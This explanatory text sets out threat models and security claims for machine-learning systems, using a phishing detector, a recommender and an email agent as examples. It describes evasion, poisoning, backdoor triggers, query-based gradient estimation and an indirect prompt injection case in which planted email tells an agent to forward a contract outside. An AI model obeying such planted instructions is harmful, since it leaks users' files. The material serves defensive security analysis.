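# Threat models for AI systems that classify, recommend and call tools

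## What a threat model is and what a security claim says

A threat model explicitly describes the attacker that a system has to withstand. It covers what the attacker can reach, know and change, what the attacker wants, what resources the attacker has, and which parts of the system the analyst trusts. Threat models are used throughout computer security. AI systems need them in particular because a learned model's behaviour depends on data, and strangers often write some of that data, before training or during use.

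Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, define a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". They pair it with a security goal, a requirement whose violation compromises something of value. A security goal is hard to test without a specified attacker. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, hold that the security of any system is measured against the adversary its designers had in mind. Mohaisen and Chen (2019), in *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, agree, and complain that researchers in machine learning and in computer systems did not seem to share these terms.

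### Three example systems

The first example is a detector that a browser vendor runs to catch phishing pages, web pages that imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords. When a user opens a page, a classifier reads its address, its text and a picture of it, then computes a score. If the score is above a threshold, the browser shows a warning instead of the page. Whoever built the page controls nearly everything the classifier reads. The vendor also retrains the classifier every week on pages that users have reported, so anyone who can file a report can add a little to the training data. If the classifier misses a phishing page, the user may type in a password, and a false alarm keeps visitors from reaching an honest business.

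The second system is a shop's product recommender. It learns from clicks, purchases and ratings, and it picks the ten products shown in a row on each customer's page. Anyone with an account can add clicks and ratings to this data, anyone with money can add purchases, and sellers write the product descriptions. The recommendations affect sales. They also affect later training data, because customers click on the products they are shown and the recommender learns from those clicks.

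The third is an email agent, where "agent" means a language model that reads outside content and calls tools that have effects. Its user types a request, such as to find a contract and answer a colleague's question about it. The agent reads the inbox, searches the user's files and sends mail in the user's name. Only the user writes the request, but anyone who knows the address can send mail to the inbox, and colleagues and outside partners write some of the files. A sent message may contain the contents of a file, and nobody can reliably recall it.

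### The parts of a threat model

Access is what the attacker can read, write or query: training data, inputs, outputs, weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) or tools. A phisher can write a page, open it in an ordinary browser to see whether the warning appears, and file reports. Researchers can easily grant an attacker more access than this without noticing. For example, some attacks on malware detectors add noise to the numbers that a detector computes from a file, such as byte counts and header fields. These attacks assume that the attacker can change those numbers directly. Mohaisen and Chen call this unrealistic, since the attacker would need to write to the detector's pipeline between the file and the model.

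Knowledge is what the analyst assumes the attacker knows about the model, the data, the defence and the user's task. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on corrupting the training data of a common type of classifier, assumes the attacker knows the whole training set. It concedes that this is generally unrealistic but defends it as a worst case. Security researchers tend to overestimate the attacker's knowledge on purpose.

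Capability is what the attacker can do with the access, including how much and how often. Two people with the same access to the shop's recommender differ in capability if one has a single account and the other has ten thousand. A constraint is a limit on the attack, such as a bound on the size of a change, a budget of money or queries, or the need to stay unnoticed. Phishing attackers face a strong constraint because a page that gets past the classifier is useless if it no longer looks like the bank's. Where a vendor labels its training pages by hand, an attacker who submits a page is also constrained because they cannot choose its label.

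The goal is the outcome the attacker wants, which may not be the obvious one. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants a filter to block traffic to a competitor's web store. An attacker with that goal would want the phishing detector to raise a false alarm, and a test that counts only misses would not detect the attack.

The trust boundary separates what the analyst assumes the attacker cannot influence from everything else. It is fairly easy to draw for the detector, because the vendor's servers and the weights are inside it and the page is outside. It is harder to draw for the email agent. The user's request is inside and the inbox is outside, but the language model receives both as one stretch of text, so the boundary falls within a single input.

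Together, these parts define the attacker class, the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. For the detector, this might be every page that costs less than 50 dollars to build, that a customer would still mistake for the bank's login page, and that its author has tried in a browser at most 100 times.

### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and indirect prompt injection

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and alters an input at the time of use so that the model handles it wrongly. A phisher might redraw the bank's logo or move the login text into an image until the score drops below the threshold.

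In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a seller can poison a recommender by having a few hundred fake accounts click on his kettle right after a best-selling toaster. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts direct tampering with the model's parameters as poisoning.

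Some poisoning attacks create a backdoor. The model behaves normally until an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return a chosen label. The attacker typically has to write to both the training data, to plant the association, and a later input, to set it off.

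Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else. For example, a stranger sends the user an email with instructions for the agent to forward the latest contract to an outside address. If the agent follows them when the user asks for a summary of the inbox, it leaks the contract, even though the stranger never had access to the agent's own prompt.

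### The general form of a security claim

A security claim is a statement that no attacker within a given threat model can cause a given harm above a given rate or below a given cost. For a system $S$, an attacker class $A$ and a harm $H$, the version about rates is

$$\text{for every attack } a \in A:\quad \Pr[\,S \text{ suffers } H \text{ under } a\,] \le p$$

and the version about costs is

$$\text{for every attack } a \in A \text{ that brings about } H:\quad \text{cost}(a) \ge c.$$

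The first of these becomes the second if $A$ contains only the attacks that cost less than $c$ and $p$ is zero.

Because the claim covers every attack in $A$, a single attack in $A$ that succeeds more often than $p$ refutes it. A hundred failed attacks don't prove it, because the worst rate among the attacks somebody tried is only a lower bound, up to sampling error, on the worst rate in the class. A proof can cover the whole class, including attacks nobody has tried.

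The rate also needs a unit, such as per email or per attacker. If each planted email has an independent 1% chance of getting the agent to leak a file, an attacker who sends 200 of them succeeds at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

The sentence "the model is robust", said of the phishing detector, leaves $A$ unspecified, since the speaker could mean a phisher who gets one try or one who can test pages all day. It also leaves $H$ unspecified, since the harm could be a stolen password or a blocked shop, and it gives neither a $p$ nor a $c$. Nobody can refute it, because whatever attack succeeds, the speaker can reply that the claim didn't cover that kind of attack. A complete version, with invented numbers, may well be false, but a tester knows what would refute it: for every page in the 50-dollar class above, the browser opens the page without a warning with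 a probability of at most 2%.

An accuracy figure doesn't supply the missing parts of a security claim either. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli point out that the usual ways of measuring accuracy assume that data in operation follow the same distribution as data from the design phase. An attacker breaks that assumption, so 99% accuracy on held-out pages is in effect a claim about performance when there is no attacker. Papernot and colleagues add that even a classifier with 100% accuracy could be wrong on every input that has zero probability under the data distribution, and an attacker can submit exactly those inputs.

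Leaving $A$ unlimited does not help either. An attacker with unbounded control of the training data can make the learner learn anything at all, as Papernot and colleagues observe, so every useful claim about poisoning contains a bound. They cite a result by Kearns and colleagues that shows how tight the bound has to be. If the attacker can alter a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ unless

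$$\beta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 10%, the limit is about 9% of the training examples an attacker can control. A vendor who promises 90% accuracy against someone who writes a fifth of the training data is promising more than any algorithm can achieve in general.

A security claim is also narrower than a statement of risk. Threat, vulnerability and risk are distinct terms, though people often use them loosely. NIST's glossary defines a threat as a circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system, or as the potential for a threat source to exploit a vulnerability. A vulnerability is the weakness. Risk, according to NIST's entry *risk*, is typically a function of how bad the impact would be and how likely the event is. For the email agent, the threat is a competitor who would like to read the user's contracts. The vulnerability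 is that the agent may follow instructions in incoming mail. The risk depends on what the contracts are worth and on how likely such an attack is to happen and to work. Removing the tool that sends mail reduces this particular risk but leaves the vulnerability in place. The probability $p$ in a security claim assumes that the attack takes place, so estimating risk also requires a separate estimate of how likely anyone is to attack.

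### From Kerckhoffs to the 2016 survey

Ciphers had threat models before computers existed. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military field cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on keeping its tables, codebooks and devices secret, so the enemy can capture them without harm. The key could stay secret. Kerckhoffs reasoned that too many people would have to carry the material and that an army might lose it in any engagement. In present terms, he drew the trust boundary around the key and assumed the enemy knew the rest of the system.

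Kerckhoffs also refuted a claim in the cost form. Some authorities argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every further message in the same key. The authorities had calculated $c$ per message, but the enemy had to do that work only once per key. Estimating $c$ for an attack on a classifier from its first success risks the same mistake, because a trick that gets one phishing page through may get a thousand through.

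Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on machine learning along three axes. The first is influence: an attack either alters training ("causative") or only probes and exploits the trained model ("exploratory"). The second is specificity, which ranges from targeting one chosen input to targeting any input. The third is the kind of violation. An integrity attack gets hostile input accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. They assumed that the learning algorithm is common knowledge, which is Kerckhoffs's second requirement applied to machine learning.

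Their 2010 article used the axes to define a game in which attacker and defender each assign a loss to every possible labelling, and it gave example scenarios. In one, a spammer wants to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first mails out a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only which words occur treats the two messages as identical. If it retrains on the harmless one before the campaign starts, the spam gets through. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, then discussed how each application limits what an adversary can do.

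Biggio and colleagues put this material into the order that much later work follows: goal, knowledge, capability. The goal becomes a quantity to maximise, for instance the share of malicious samples that the classifier accepts. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) credits that step to Laskov and Kloft. Knowledge has five components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its type of decision function, the trained parameters, and any feedback from the classifier. Capability covers

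- whether the attacker influences training or only later inputs,
- whether and how far the attack shifts the proportions of the classes,
- how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones,
- which features can change and by how much, given that some cannot change independently and that a malicious sample still has to work.

From these, the designer derives the best attack strategy, assuming a rational attacker, and generates test data to match. This was the main advance, because designers could now run the threat model as an experiment before deployment.

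Papernot and colleagues looked beyond the classifier to the whole pipeline around it, in which input is collected and processed, the model computes an output, and a person or machine acts on that output. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. They also drew the boundaries between terms differently, counting information about the model as a capability. They use "white-box" for an attacker who has *some* information about the model or its training data. Nine years later, Vassilev and colleagues reserve that term for full knowledge and use "gray-box" for anything between full knowledge and almost none. Two results with the same label may therefore concern quite different attackers, and the only way to tell is to check what the attacker was given in each experiment.

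The 2016 survey and the work before it concentrated on classifiers. "Class proportions" and "features" have no obvious counterpart in an agent that reads email. Vassilev and colleagues keep goals, capabilities and knowledge as headings. For generative models, they add a capability called resource control, which means that the attacker controls an outside resource the model consumes while in use, such as the email agent's inbox.

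## When a result against one attacker holds for another

Testers can seldom measure a system against the attackers its owner worries about. The vendor of the phishing detector might hire a firm to attack it for a week, but the phishers who attack it afterwards will know less about it and have more time. Whether the vendor can infer anything about phishers from the firm's result depends on how the two attacker classes relate.

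### The inclusion argument

For a system $S$ and a harm $H$, let $r(a)$ be the probability that $S$ suffers $H$ under an attack $a$, and let $R(A)$ be the worst case over an attacker class $A$:

$$R(A) = \sup_{a \in A} r(a).$$

A security claim about rates then amounts to $R(A) \le p$. Suppose that every attack in $A$ is also in a class $B$. Anyone who chooses from $B$ can choose whatever works best in $A$, so the best attack in $A$ does no better than the best in $B$:

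$$A \subseteq B \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(A) \le R(B).$$

A defence that holds against $B$ therefore also holds against $A$, and an attack that works within $A$ also works within $B$, since it belongs to both. For example, if the detector withstands phishers who can try a page in a browser 100 times, it also withstands those limited to ten tries. A trick that gets through within ten tries is also available to phishers who have 100.

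A defense that holds against a weaker attacker may still fail against a stronger one. For example, a detector that withstands ten tries may fail on the eleventh. Nor does an attack that works for a stronger attacker always work for a weaker one. A phisher whom the vendor blocks after ten tries can't use a trick that takes 80.

The argument applies to an attacker's knowledge as well as the number of tries, because an attacker can ignore what they know. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one". An attacker who has the weights can therefore use every attack open to one who doesn't, provided both may make the same changes to the input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) confine their advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* to white-box tests for this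 reason, because robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the other way round.

Testers can also use inclusion to check their own work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they get 30% of phishing pages past the detector without its weights and only 10% with them. An attacker with the weights could have submitted the same pages, so the true rate for that attacker is at least 30%, and the white-box test missed some successful attacks. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and found it in several published defences.

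### Overstated security and overstated danger

A defence that stops a weak attacker may fail against a stronger one, so testing a system only against attackers weaker than the real ones doesn't show that it is secure. Similarly, an attack that needs more access than real attackers have doesn't show that the system is dangerous to use, because the attack may fail without that access.

A single threat model can make an attack result strong and a defence result weak, because attack results carry over to stronger attackers and defence results carry over to weaker ones. Carlini and Wagner once attacked several defences while assuming an attacker who did not know that any defence was there, to show that some of the defences failed even then. That is a strong result, since every better-informed attacker can do the same. A defence that survives such an attacker has passed only the weakest test. Carlini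 and colleagues report that the two now regret not having made this explicit, and that they discourage others from citing their paper to justify testing defences that way.

Research on network intrusion detectors, which classify traffic as normal or hostile, often overstates the danger of attacks. Researchers commonly attack these detectors using gradients, which show what small change to the input would raise the model's error fastest. Computing a gradient directly requires the model's weights. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), real attackers don't have access to a deployed detector's weights, and its operators don't let outsiders query it. The features it reads also depend on one another, so an attacker can't set them freely. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) criticizes published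 "real-world" attacks on similar grounds. In some, success would not give a real attacker what they want. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it.

An attack may need less access than its first demonstration used, however. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, estimated gradients from a model's outputs alone. For an input $x$ and a score $f$ that the attacker wants to lower, their method draws a random direction $v$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, takes a small step $\delta$ each way, and computes

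$$g = \frac{f(x+\delta v) - f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v.$$

Averaging $g$ over many directions approximates the gradient and takes two queries per direction. An attacker could also do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. Both methods need feedback, and a phisher who sees only whether a warning appears gets much less of it than one who sees a numerical score. A researcher who has broken the detector using its weights has good reason to suspect that phishers could break it too, but has to repeat the attack with a phisher's access to show it.

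### When neither attacker class contains the other

If attacker classes differ in only one respect, such as the number of tries, each stronger class includes the weaker ones. Mohaisen and Chen propose arranging attacker models in a hierarchy, which works if the attackers differ only in knowledge. But a laboratory attacker usually differs from a real one in several respects, and is stronger in some and weaker in others.

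Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defending classifiers, mostly image classifiers. The attacker receives a randomly drawn input $x$ and may submit only some $x'$ close to it, for example with

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

so that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. In the white-box version, the attacker also knows the weights. A phisher knows nothing about the weights but writes the page himself and may redraw all of it, as long as customers still take it for the bank's. The laboratory attacker can compute changes that the phisher can't, and the phisher can submit pages that the laboratory attacker may not. Neither class contains the other, so the inclusion argument yields nothing in either direction.

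The same mismatch appears in other applications. Carlini's slides *Adversarial attacks that matter* list what changes when researchers move from the laboratory to real systems. Attackers of a content filter have a limited number of queries and know neither the network's architecture nor how the filter processes images. Attackers of a malware detector can hardly query it, but they need not keep their changes small.

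Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defence that holds against one attacker can fail completely against another. They tested the best defence then known for a classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers had built it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the background as much as they liked. A person could still read every digit, but the defence was 0% robust to this attack. In a second attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the weights, architecture or training data. This attack took a median of six queries to find an error.

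Raising $\varepsilon$ until it covered these attacks would not have helped, because the attacker class had the wrong shape. The altered images lay so far from the originals that a ball around one digit large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits, and no classifier should give all of those the same label.

Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attackers. They defend the small-change threat model because its precision helps researchers make progress, and because they think a model that fails under small changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models as well. The second argument is convincing wherever real attackers can make all the small changes and more. It does not account for differences in what attackers know, since an attacker who may change any pixel still has to find out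 which ones to change.

Results sometimes carry over between attackers who are not nested, but this has to be checked case by case. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) checked it for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained models on examples from attacks that need little computation but ignore what a real text, traffic flow or program has to look like, then tested the models against attacks that produce working examples. This training protected the botnet detectors effectively. It gave limited protection for text classification and little or none for malware detection, however many examples the researchers used.

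In their explanation, quickly generated examples help if they move an input in the same direction as the realistic attack does, and about as far relative to the distance between classes. In the malware case, the examples moved inputs in other directions and not nearly far enough. Such examples are still very tempting to use, because each took 0.002 seconds to generate, compared with 45.3 seconds for the realistic malware attack.

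If neither class contains the other, a tester can test against both. The worst case over both classes is the larger of their two worst cases, $R(A \cup B) = \max\{R(A), R(B)\}$. The vendor of the phishing detector would then need both a white-box test with small changes and a test in which people with ordinary browsers redraw pages, even if the detector did well on one of them.

### From a test to a deployed system

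Inclusion is only one of the premises behind a claim about a deployed system. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Every attack open to the real attackers is in the class that the testers considered.
2. The deployed system is the system they tested.
3. They found the best attack in that class.
4. That attack succeeded at a rate of at most $p$.

Therefore no real attacker causes the harm at a rate above $p$. The argument is valid, so if a real attacker exceeds $p$, at least one premise is false.

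The second premise fails easily. The vendor retrains the phishing detector every week, so after seven days a test result describes a model that browsers no longer use. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model on its own, although companies run models inside larger pipelines. The rest of the pipeline can make the system more or less secure than the model alone. A forged number plate that fools a traffic camera's classifier may achieve nothing if a person then looks at the photograph. But a perfect stop-sign classifier doesn't help if someone has knocked the sign over, which Gilmer and colleagues note is easier than altering it subtly.

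Even a proof covers only the system it models. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives an example from outside machine learning. Murray and co-authors proved that in seL4, the core of an operating system, information flows through storage only where the security policy permits. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a processor side channel, which leaks information through a by-product of computation such as timing. Spectre violates the proved property through processor behaviour that the proof did not model.

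The third premise is harder still to establish, because testers try only some set of attacks $T$ within the class $A$. The worst rate among these is only a lower bound,

$$\max_{a \in T} r(a) \le R(A),$$

so a measured 0% is compatible with any true worst case, including 100%.

If one attack fails in 300 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 1%, since an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 300 with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. More attempts make that estimate more precise but don't show whether an untried attack would work. Random trials are a poor way to find such attacks. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

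Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to a particular attack as the gap between the true worst case and the measured one. They reran published defences of image classifiers against stronger attacks. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% for one defence, from 75% to below 10% for another, and from 36% and 15% to at or near zero for two more. In the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defences from a single conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). In most of these cases, the original attacks had missed a weakness that was already there.

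Results still differ between attackers on newer systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models and broke all of them, fully or substantially. On a subset of their scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A tester with only the automated search would have wrongly concluded that the defences held in nearly a third of those cases.

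Testers can also understate the worst case by averaging each attack's results separately. Suppose two tricks each get a different half of all phishing pages past the detector. Each has a 50% success rate, but a phisher who can try both gets every page through. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each input before averaging.

Failed attacks are still useful evidence. One defence that Uesato and colleagues tested, which trains the model on attacked images, did not collapse under the attacks that defeated the others. That is a reason to trust it more, though how much more depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. A proof of robustness can replace the search for successful attacks altogether, but Carlini and colleagues note that the proofs available for neural networks in 2019 typically covered only small changes to a specific set of inputs.

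### Worst-case and realistic attackers

The obvious way to satisfy the first premise is to assume the strongest attacker imaginable. A defence that holds against that attacker also holds against any weaker one, because the weaker attacker's options are all available to the stronger one. A worst-case assumption therefore seems harmless.

A defence that holds against a "worst-case" attacker can still fail against another attacker in practice. "Worst case" often means an attacker with full knowledge but a tight limit on changes to the input, and a phisher is not bound by that limit. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed also increased the model's errors on ordinary inputs, which makes the model more vulnerable to an attacker who submits unaltered inputs until it gets one wrong.

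Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attackers turn up. Let a defence raise the error rate on ordinary inputs from $e_0$ to $e_1$ and lower it on attacked inputs from $a_0$ to $a_1$. If a share $q$ of all inputs are attacks and every error counts the same, the defence reduces total errors only if

$$q > \frac{e_1 - e_0}{(e_1 - e_0) + (a_0 - a_1)}.$$

If a defence raises the error rate from 1% to 3% on ordinary inputs and lowers it from 80% to 40% on attacked ones, it reduces total errors only when more than about 4.8% of inputs are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure comes from a ten-step attack, and the true threshold would be higher if a stronger attack did more damage to the defended model.

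Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others about how to count errors. They argue that a classifier that is wrong on a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. He replies that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He thinks a defence could be worthwhile even if it added scattered errors, as long as it removed the predictable ones. Both sides agree that the choice should reflect the conditions of deployment.

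A policy of always assuming the worst also has no stopping point. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show that a system is secure. An attack can show that a set of precautions is insufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary. People therefore keep adding precautions in response to new attacks, real or imagined, and never observe anything that would justify removing one.

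Defenders of worst-case modelling suspect that threat models described as "realistic" often rely on secrecy. Such reliance goes against Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when attackers know everything about it except the key, and some recent evidence also counts against it. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence for agents that depends on a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time with knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded 76% of the time even without it.

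Some researchers respond that real attackers behave differently from the ones in papers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point to abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. This is a good reason to test simple tactics first but a weaker reason to test only those, since attackers may be using simple tactics only because they still work.

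Separating limits on an attacker's knowledge from limits on access resolves much of the disagreement. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A password passes that test. A model's weights are hard to replace, because that means training again, and an attacker with enough queries may learn a good deal about how the model behaves. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that attackers won't work out how a filter functions. A limit on access is a realistic assumption when the operator can enforce and audit it. For example, a website that bans an account after its first prohibited upload gives an attacker one try per account, although the threat model still has to allow for attackers who open new accounts.

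Even an enforced limit on the attacker may not last. The vendor of the phishing detector might move the model into the browser to make it faster, which would give every phisher a copy of the weights. Computing power also gets cheaper. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of it, and they distinguish cryptographically hard problems from those that take a few days on a graphics processor. They would not call a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster can overcome it in 24 hours.

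This is a sound argument for testing against stronger attackers than those seen so far. But a demonstration that assumes leaked weights is still not evidence of danger while the weights are secret. Once they leak, the old claim about attackers without the weights may remain true, but it no longer covers the people attacking the system, and the first premise of the deployment argument is false. A vendor who has tested both with and without the weights knows in advance how much protection a leak would remove.

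## What the attacker can reach

A threat model has to list each kind of access the attacker has, because an attack that is easy with one kind may be impossible with another.

### Reading, writing and querying

An attacker may be able to read part of a system, write to it, or query the model. Read access lets the attacker see that part without changing it, while write access lets the attacker change it, possibly without ever seeing the result. Querying means submitting an input and seeing something of what the model does with it. Attackers also have access at different times. A seller who adds clicks to the shop's data writes at training time, while a phisher who loads his page in a browser queries the model when it is in use. A stranger who emails the agent's user can write to what the agent reads but can't query the agent, because its answers go to the user.

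*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes eleven kinds of access. It separates raw data from prepared training data, and training examples from their labels. It also includes access to sensors, which an attacker has if they can change an object in front of a camera. It lists knowledge separately, because an attacker may know which public model a company uses without having access to the company's copy.

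The table below shows roughly the least access each attack needs, and builds on a list by Grosse and colleagues of the six most studied attacks. Three of the six try to uncover secrets. Model stealing copies a model's behaviour from its outputs, membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data, and property inference works out general facts about that data. A transfer attack is an evasion attack that the attacker develops on a different model and then tries on the target.

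| Attack | Access at training time | Access at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | write examples or labels | none |
| Backdoor | write examples, or supply the base model | write an input that contains the trigger |
| White-box evasion | none | read the weights, write an input |
| Black-box evasion by queries | none | write many inputs, read scores or labels |
| Transfer evasion | none | write one input |
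| Model stealing | none | write inputs, read outputs |
| Membership inference | none | write inputs, read outputs |
| Property inference | none | read the weights |
| Indirect prompt injection | none | write content that the agent reads |

Many published attacks assume more than this. For instance, Grosse and colleagues say that poisoning requires knowledge of the training data, although a rough idea of the data is sometimes enough.

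### What a query gives back

A phisher imitating a bank's page can keep every change that lowers the detector's score if he can see that score. If he sees only whether a warning appears, he learns nothing from most changes, because the score stays above the threshold. He can still start with a harmless page that triggers no warning and add parts of the bank's page until the warning appears. He then knows one point on the boundary between the two outcomes and can look for others closer to the page he wants.

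Hiding the scores slows attackers down, but by less than it used to. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first label-only attack of this kind on image classifiers took more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that fool the classifier. Later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In the paper's test on ordinary photographs, an attack called RayS took a median of 328 queries. An operator who set a limit of 1,000 queries based on the first attack could therefore have been vulnerable to later ones.

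*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker gets back: scores for every class, scores for the few most likely classes, or only a label. Few researchers had studied attacks that use only the top few scores. The paper introduced the strongest such attack at the time, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use labels alone. An attacker who sees the top scores also sees the label, so they can use the better attacks too. The weak result reflects how little work had gone into that setting and doesn't show that returning a few scores is safe.

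Some attackers can't query the target model before they attack. A malware author, for example, may have no access to the victim's detector before sending the file, and has to rely on a transfer attack or a guess. At the other extreme, a company may ship customers a model that runs inside a protected part of the processor, so they can query it without limit but can't read its weights.

### A survey of 271 practitioners

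Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often third parties have each kind of access to real systems. They recruited from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through social media, Slack communities, LinkedIn and personal contacts, and did not pay respondents. In an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, respondents picked one project and reported whether third parties could reach its training data, parameters, inputs and outputs. They also estimated how many outputs a third party could query over the model's lifetime and how much of the training data came from public sources. Of the 271 respondents, 201 answered every question. The percentages here are shares of all 271 unless stated otherwise, so missing answers lower them.

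The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of the 271 respondents, let third parties submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% allowed no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs but showed no outputs. No other combination reached 3%. The remaining figures exclude the 68 respondents (25.1%) who skipped at least one of the four access questions. Among the 203 who answered all four, about 44% allowed inputs and showed outputs, and about a third allowed no access.

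White-box evasion was possible in 4.1% of the sample and black-box evasion in 34.6%. Only 6.6% made their training data accessible to third parties, and in 4.7% an attacker with that access could also submit an input that sets off a backdoor.

Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that published attacks need, using earlier surveys of the literature:

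| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

The first row may include some models that allow a few queries, because "fewer than ten" is the lowest option in the printed questionnaire.

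Most practitioners allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the papers assume something in between. The published attacks are still useful, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a model that allows a million. Such an attack has enough queries for about 24% of the sample, and one that needs fewer than 100 has enough for between 29% and 44%. Reducing the number of queries an attack needs therefore matters mainly because it brings models with very low query limits within reach.

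The mismatch is worse for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 alter between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three alter more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 fall in the same range. Grosse and colleagues had no direct figure for how much data an attacker could alter, so they used the share that comes from public sources. Of their respondents, 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% used less than 10%. At most an estimated 10.7% took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, and up to 30.3% took more. The last two figures are estimates because the answer options jump from 15% to 25%, and 20.7% of respondents gave no answer. Even this comparison makes the papers' assumptions look more realistic than they are, because a company can take 60% of its data from the web without any one person being able to write a fifth of it.

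The respondents could report only the channels they knew about. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, which would suit a random sample but is probably too small for these volunteers, who were mostly from Europe and North America. The survey also groups clients with employees rather than with third parties, so a system open to any paying customer may count as closed. The survey can't show how many of the models that answer queries return scores, because the researchers dropped that question as too specific after trial runs.

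The sample also predates the widespread use of agents. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT from the questionnaire, and they didn't ask about tools or documents that a model reads while working. Someone who ran an email agent could have answered truthfully that no third party could query it, even though anyone with its address could send it a message. The percentages describe the kind of models that companies trained or fine-tuned in 2023, not today's agents.

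### When a query costs an account

A single query budget treats all queries as equally expensive. On a site that bans pornography, however, uploading a holiday photo costs next to nothing, while uploading a picture that the filter catches may cost the user their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count two kinds of query:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

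where $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the filter flags. In the existing attacks they tested, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of all queries.

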